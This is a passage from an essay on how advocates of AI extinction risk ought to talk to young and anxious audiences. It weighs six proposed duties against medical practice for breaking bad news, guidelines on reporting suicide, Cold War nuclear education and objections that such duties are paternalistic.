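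Yudkowsky's answer was honest. He believed it, he said "probably", and he admitted that he had no good advice, which many adults would have hidden. But he gave no odds, didn't mention that most researchers think extinction is far less likely than he does, and didn't say whether a seventeen-year-old should finish school.

Yudkowsky left out the disagreement over how likely extinction is, and it changes the advice. Suppose that studying and saving take away 10 units of a teenager's enjoyment now and bring 100 units later if humanity survives. They are worthwhile if the chance of survival is above 10 percent, so they aren't worthwhile if extinction is 95 percent likely but clearly are if it is 10 percent likely. A teenager who is 90 percent sure of the 95 percent estimate, and otherwise trusts the lower one, should put the chance of survival at 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 90 = 13.5 percent, and keep studying.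 Yudkowsky's advice therefore suits only listeners who have almost no doubt that he is right.

He could have given better advice without changing his mind. He could have said that he expects AI to kill everyone unless governments stop it, that most experts give much lower odds, and that young people should therefore enjoy the present and still finish school. He could have added that no sixteen-year-old is responsible for fixing this, and that anyone losing sleep over it should talk to someone they trust.

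### Six possible duties

That version follows most of the rules one might propose for advocates with young or anxious listeners:

- State your own odds, and say that experts disagree.
- Keep what you believe apart from what you feel.
- Offer something to do, without inventing hope.
- Don't aim scenes of death at children.
- Don't make listeners look after you.
- Tell people where to find help.

Readers of "death with dignity" badly needed the first of these. Ruby's *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom*, which came out within two weeks of that essay, stated in a footnote that there was no broad consensus on the odds. Ruby leaned towards Yudkowsky's view but urged readers to work out their own. A layperson who had followed the subject for years replied that they still couldn't tell which experts to trust, and that the forum's advice seemed to be to expect death, quit work and borrow money for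 a degree in machine learning. Ruby answered that the opinions of forum users were not enough reason to take on debt. Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky was an extreme pessimist even among safety researchers, and saw little reason to trust him over Paul Christiano. This was probably the most useful answer, because a layperson can use it without following the technical arguments.

Hearing that experts disagree can also make people more anxious. "The uncertainty is not a comfort; it's the heart of the problem," a MIRI employee wrote in a later discussion of young people's fears. He was thinking mainly of careers, since nobody can say which jobs will exist. But hiding the disagreement only delays when young people find out about it, and they then have good reason to feel misled.

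Keeping belief and feeling apart matters more with anxious listeners, who may already treat their own fear as a sign of danger. Advocates disagree about how closely the two should be linked. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022) collects essays on coping with the risk. Some defend sorrow as a rational response to terrible facts, while another questions whether a person in a doomed world must be glum. A speaker who sounds too detached may seem insincere, but the duty to separate belief from feeling doesn't require a flat voice. An advocate can say, "I'm frightened, but some people who know as much as I do are less worried."

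The third duty has caused the most argument. In 2023 a user called tcelferact complained on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can, that titles such as "We're All Gonna Die" were extremely hard to take and drove them away. tcelferact asked writers only to consider what they wanted readers to do with a realistic view, not to hide it. Yudkowsky's essay in TIME did well by that test, since it was harrowing but called for particular policies. One reader objected that knowing what is true matters more than a forum's emotional climate, and another agreed that truthfulness should take priority when the two conflict.

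Writers shouldn't have to suggest an action before they can publish bad news. An astronomer who finds an asteroid that nobody can deflect should still announce it. But if people can do something, mentioning it doesn't make the warning less true, and frightening messages usually work better when they include a remedy. Somebody also proposed tags that would let overwhelmed readers hide pessimistic posts, but tcelferact disliked the idea because people who filter out only the bad news get a distorted picture.

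The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that despair is among the least useful emotions because it makes people passive, like an animal playing dead. He preferred moral outrage, which brings people together against a threat, though he admitted that it can lead to tribalism and violence. That risk is serious with young listeners, and it is harder to dismiss after the firebomb at Sam Altman's house.

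Most teenagers can also do very little about AI. An advocate who invents a task to cheer them up gives them false hope and may leave them feeling responsible for the outcome. *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* handles this better by telling readers that they may not be in a position to contribute yet, and that this is okay.

The duty not to aim scenes of death at children exists because children can do so little in response. A nine-year-old can't weigh the odds, can't lobby a government and usually can't leave the room. But people who post online don't know who is reading, and a ban on everything a child might see would cover most of the news. The duty therefore makes sense only where the speaker has chosen a young audience, as in a school talk, a video made for teenagers or a reply to someone who says they are fourteen. Yudkowsky wrote his story of the lost tooth, which is about a child,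 for the adult readers of a news magazine. His answer to Fridman was addressed to high school students but contained no such scene.

### Who comforts whom

The fifth duty concerns power. Guest (2026), a cognitive scientist in the Netherlands, writes in *Anxiety* as a critic of AI in universities, not about extinction. She has watched senior academics pour out their feelings to students, who then have to comfort them. She calls it abusive to expect students or supervisees to manage one's emotions. The student probably came with a problem of their own and is unlikely to ask a professor they depend on to stop.

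Guest then worries that her essay about her own crying and lost sleep may do the same to her readers. She decides that "a website is not a classroom", since she has no power over her readers and they can stop reading. This distinction seems right, because a laboratory head who breaks down in front of doctoral students has power over them, and they cannot easily leave.

Some readers find it harder than others to shrug off a writer's despair, though. Olle Häggström (2024), a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, gave the example of safety researchers who admire Yudkowsky as a pioneer. tcelferact suspected that some people write gloomily to relieve their own anxiety by making others anxious too. Readers can't easily tell when this is happening, but before posting, writers can ask themselves whether they're doing it.

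A strict rule against sharing distress would also do harm. People often keep quiet about their fear to avoid upsetting anyone, and their friends may then think that nobody else is afraid. An 18-year-old commented on *Turning 20 in the probable pre apocalypse*, a frank post by another young person, "It struck me that I am not alone." The commenter had just held what may have been China's first Secular Solstice, for three people. Someone of the same age who admits to being afraid offers listeners company and asks very little of them.

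Telling people where to find help can sound insulting, though it looks like the easiest of the six duties, because a counsellor's number printed under a factual claim may suggest that anyone who believes the claim is ill. People can accept treatment without giving up the belief, as did a forum user quoted in *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*. This person sought counselling after coming to expect advanced AI about twenty years sooner, a change that felt like a terminal diagnosis. Antidepressants helped. The user still saves for retirement, throws more parties, and has moved to a career in AI.

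### How doctors break bad news

Doctors once thought it kinder not to tell patients that they had cancer. In 1961 Donald Oken reported that 90 percent of the physicians he surveyed in Chicago generally preferred not to tell them. When Dennis Novack and colleagues used the same questionnaire at another hospital in the late 1970s, 97 percent preferred to tell them. Doctors then had to learn how to break the news, and in 2000 Walter Baile, Robert Buckman and colleagues published a six-step procedure for cancer doctors called SPIKES. A public speaker can adapt most of the steps.

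| Step | What the doctor does | What an advocate can do |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Finds a private place and enough time | Keep the worst news out of headlines and parting remarks |
| Perception | Asks what the patient already understands | Ask a live audience what they have heard and what worries them |
| Invitation | Asks how much the patient wants to know | Say what is coming, so that people can leave |
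| Knowledge | Gives the facts plainly, a little at a time | Give the event, the odds and the condition |
| Emotions | Stops to respond to the patient's feelings | Allow time for questions and stay afterwards |
| Strategy and summary | Discusses what happens next | Say what listeners can do and what they needn't do |

Baile and colleagues warn against excessive bluntness, which tends to leave patients isolated and angry. They also tell doctors not to say that nothing more can be done, because a patient who can't be cured may still want relief from pain. Doctors can follow both rules and still give the same prognosis.

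Public warnings skip the third step most often. A headline announcing everyone's death reaches people before they can decide whether they want to know. *Another Way to Be Okay* does better. Its opening says that it is for people who are already "pretty freaked out" and cheerfully encourages everyone else to stop reading.

Researchers have also studied whether a frank prognosis destroys hope. Jennifer Mack and colleagues surveyed 194 parents of children with cancer in Boston. Of these parents, 87 percent wanted as much information as possible about the prognosis, and 36 percent found that information very or extremely upsetting. The upset parents were more likely than the others to want to know more. Parents who remembered hearing more about the prognosis were also more likely to say that the way the doctor talked to them made them feel hopeful, with the odds 1.77 times as high for each additional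 element they recalled. Among parents whose child had less than a 25 percent chance of a cure, the odds were about 6 times as high for each element, though this group was much smaller.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that frankness destroys hope, though it doesn't prove that frankness creates it, since parents who trust their doctor may both ask more questions and feel more hopeful. Andrea Enzinger and colleagues found something similar in 590 adults with advanced cancer. About 71 percent wanted to know their life expectancy, but only 18 percent remembered a doctor telling them. Among patients willing to guess how long they would live, the median estimate was 12 months for those who remembered being told and 48 months for the others. Those who remembered being told were no sadder or more anxious after the researchers adjusted for other differences, and they got on with their doctors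 just as well.

Ryan Nipp and colleagues studied 350 people who had recently learned they had incurable cancer. Those who described themselves as terminally ill had more depression and anxiety, and a worse quality of life, than those who didn't. Some were probably sicker, which could explain both how they described themselves and why they felt worse. It is also possible that believing one is dying hurts a great deal, even if being told carefully does little harm.

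Talking to children about death may be less harmful than many adults fear. Ulrika Kreicbergs and colleagues asked Swedish parents who had lost a child to cancer whether they had talked about death with the child. None of the 147 who had talked about it regretted doing so, while 69 of the 258 who hadn't (27 percent) wished they had. These parents knew their children well and could choose the moment, so the study supports honest conversation at home much more than it supports a stranger's talk to a school assembly.

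The comparison with medicine is imperfect. A doctor is talking to one patient, who has usually come for an answer and can say how much of it they want, while an advocate has thousands of listeners and can't adjust to each. A diagnosis is also much better established than a forecast of extinction, and a patient wrongly told that they are dying may get a second opinion that settles the matter. Most advocates want their listeners to support a cause, whereas doctors don't usually want anything from their patients. These differences are all reasons for advocates to be more careful than doctors about how certain they sound, but they aren't reasons to hide the risk.

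### What newspapers learned about suicide

Journalists have a similar problem when they report suicides, because accurate stories can endanger readers. In 1987 Viennese newspapers agreed to stop running dramatic reports of suicides on the city's underground, and these deaths fell by more than 80 percent within six months. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues' 2020 analysis of 20 studies found that suicides rose by about 13 percent in the month or two after the media reported a celebrity's suicide.

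The World Health Organization therefore advises journalists covering suicide to avoid sensational language, prominent placement and details of the method, and to say where readers can get help. It also encourages stories about people who coped. Niederkrotenthaler's group found in 2010 that Austrian articles about people who considered suicide but got through the crisis were associated with lower suicide rates afterwards. They named this the Papageno effect, after the character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* whom three boys talk out of killing himself.

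Advocates can give the whole warning without dwelling on a particular child's death, much as a newspaper can report a suicide without describing it closely. They can also let frightened people hear from others who believe the same thing and are coping. Such accounts already seem to help. A commenter on *A dialogue with myself concerning Eliezer Yudkowsky*, who had been "spiraling" and paralysed by fear after reading Yudkowsky, thanked the writer for a post that helped.

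But guidelines on reporting suicide exist because some readers imitate what they read, and readers can't imitate human extinction. The harm those guidelines prevent also shows up in death statistics, whereas nobody has measured the harm that warnings about AI do. And while newspapers can leave out how someone died with almost no loss to the public, citizens can't judge the claim that AI might kill people without knowing how it might do so.

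### Nuclear war in the classroom

American educators argued about much the same duties in the 1980s. In 1983 the National Education Association, the country's largest teachers' union, published *Choices*, a junior high school unit on nuclear war produced with the Union of Concerned Scientists. The rival American Federation of Teachers objected, and President Reagan told its convention that such guides seemed aimed more at "frightening and brainwashing American schoolchildren" than at helping them learn.

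Joseph Adelson and Chester Finn took up the case two years later in "Terrorizing Children", which attacked both the surveys of children's fears and the lessons. They thought children needed adults to make them feel safe. Instead, they argued, teachers were frightening pupils about something no child can control, then steering them towards one side's view of disarmament. Educators for Social Responsibility, a group of teachers who promoted nuclear education, replied that children had already learned about the bomb from television and from their parents' faces. The group argued that if adults refused to discuss it, children would conclude that the adults either didn't care or were too scared to talk.

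Both sides had a good point, but they were partly talking about different things. Deciding to discuss a frightening subject with children who raise it is separate from deciding to recruit them to a policy. A teacher can answer a pupil's questions about nuclear war truthfully and explain what the government and its critics each think, without trying to influence the pupil's opinion on disarmament. Adelson and Finn's complaint applies much more strongly to a teacher who frightens the class and then offers a petition.

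Television companies found a workable compromise in November 1983, when about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. ABC warned that the film might be too much for young children and urged families to watch it together. Local stations set up telephone lines staffed by counsellors. Psychologists who questioned viewers afterwards mostly found that the film had affected viewers' feelings and opinions less than either side of the debate over the film had predicted.

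The comparison with schools is close when an advocate speaks to a class, because pupils have to attend and the teacher marks their work. It is much weaker for essays and podcasts. Nuclear danger was also easier to explain to a child, because the weapons existed and everybody agreed about what they did, but disagreed about policy. A fair lesson about AI would also have to explain that experts disagree about whether the danger is real.

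### What advocates have offered so far

People who worry about AI have written a lot of advice for each other. The rest of *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* advises readers to be gentle with themselves, since coming to terms with the situation could take months, and to avoid rash action. It also warns against irreversible political stunts, because others have probably considered them and held back for good reasons. In 2022 Ruby could reassure people that nobody expected human-level AI that year. That kind of reassurance is harder to give now that Christiano estimates a roughly 10 percent risk of takeover within a year, but his estimate doesn't give a frightened student a better reason to do something drastic.

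Scammell and DivineMango, who published their collection of essays in April 2022 and expanded it a year later, warn that talk of doom can make existing mental health conditions worse. They tell anyone in a crisis to see a professional. Because an approach that suits one person may be bad for another, the essays range from grief to a programmer's delight at facing a problem worthy of him. One essay compares a 2 percent chance of an AI apocalypse with the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash (about 1 percent) or of cancer (14 percent). Parents have children despite those risks and teach them to wear seat belts. The comparison is useful at 2 percent, but the compilers point out that the argument weakens if the near-term risk is above about 40 percent.

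The collection is thoughtful, but it mainly serves people who already read long essays about alignment and may work in the field. A fifteen-year-old who sees a viral post is unlikely to find it. The posts that reach the most people would need to include such advice, or at least link to it.

At the end of 2025, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, wrote *You will be OK* for young readers after *Turning 20 in the probable pre apocalypse* left him worried about them. He advised them that if doom beyond their control has probability X, they should concentrate on the remaining 1 − X. He wrote that Americans and Russians lived through the Cold War this way, and that people can wear a seat belt and then stop thinking about crashes.

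Many readers objected to the title, since nobody can promise that. Barak added a note explaining he meant they would most likely be OK and should mostly live as if they will be. One reader accepted this as advice but pointed out that people rightly think about many dangers with odds far below 50 percent. The MIRI employee who had written about uncertainty was much harsher, describing Barak as someone earning millions from what could be humanity's biggest mistake while telling its possible victims to lighten up. He also said Barak had misunderstood the fear, much of which was about finding work and having no safety net if one chose wrongly.

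Barak took this well, and said after a long exchange that he now understood better. Reassurance has to meet much the same standards as a warning, and a doctor following SPIKES would have asked what the patient was worried about before saying anything comforting. Barak's advice about living as though one has a future is sound, but it addressed the wrong worry for readers who feared unemployment, and it came from someone with a stake in the industry that caused their fear.

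### The case against special duties

Some people would reject most of this as paternalism. If extinction is likely, upset listeners have understood the situation, and an advocate who shields them from it treats them as less than adults. Doctors who withheld cancer diagnoses from patients in 1961 also believed they were being kind. Anxious people can often reason perfectly well, and an early warning may be more useful to them than to anyone else if it lets them prepare.

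Young people's stake in the future is also a reason to be frank with them. Many can vote, and some lead campaigns. Greta Thunberg was 16 when she told business leaders at Davos, "I want you to panic." Her speech does not easily fit any rule that treats frightening speech as something adults do to children.

The objection about tone comes mainly from climate writers. Szumer (2021), in *Existential therapy for the end of civilisation*, quotes the essayist Mary Annaïse Heglar, who complained that the climate movement insists on hope and forbids alarm, and that this tone-policing "makes the climate conversation impossible to have with any real honesty". Szumer had felt this himself. Mainstream groups told him that possible tipping points were "worrying", at a time when he couldn't have brunch with friends without imagining the Book of Revelation. He found more comfort in Roy Scranton, who says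 civilisation is already dead. Szumer warns that people who can't find emotional honesty among activists will look for it in writers like Scranton.

Demands for a hopeful tone can also make the public less safe. Häggström points out that undue optimism may encourage decision-makers to push ahead recklessly with unsafe technology, while the extra caution from undue pessimism is less obviously catastrophic. But he adds that too much pessimism may make researchers, politicians and the public give up.

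These objections are strong against any duty to sound hopeful, to wait until listeners feel ready, or to keep the odds from people under 18. They are much weaker against the six duties, which mostly require advocates to say more. Telling a student that most experts give lower odds isn't paternalistic, because it gives the student a fact they may not have. Keeping a bedtime-style death scene out of a primary school is paternalistic, but adults owe nine-year-olds some paternalism. Advocates should, however, let anxious adults decide how much they want to hear.

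Szumer takes a similar position. He thinks writers can convey the horrors of a possible future viscerally, "even brutally", without declaring that everyone is doomed. He is scared and pessimistic himself, and says he would shout it from the rooftops if he thought civilisation was doomed, but he thinks political choices can still make an enormous difference.
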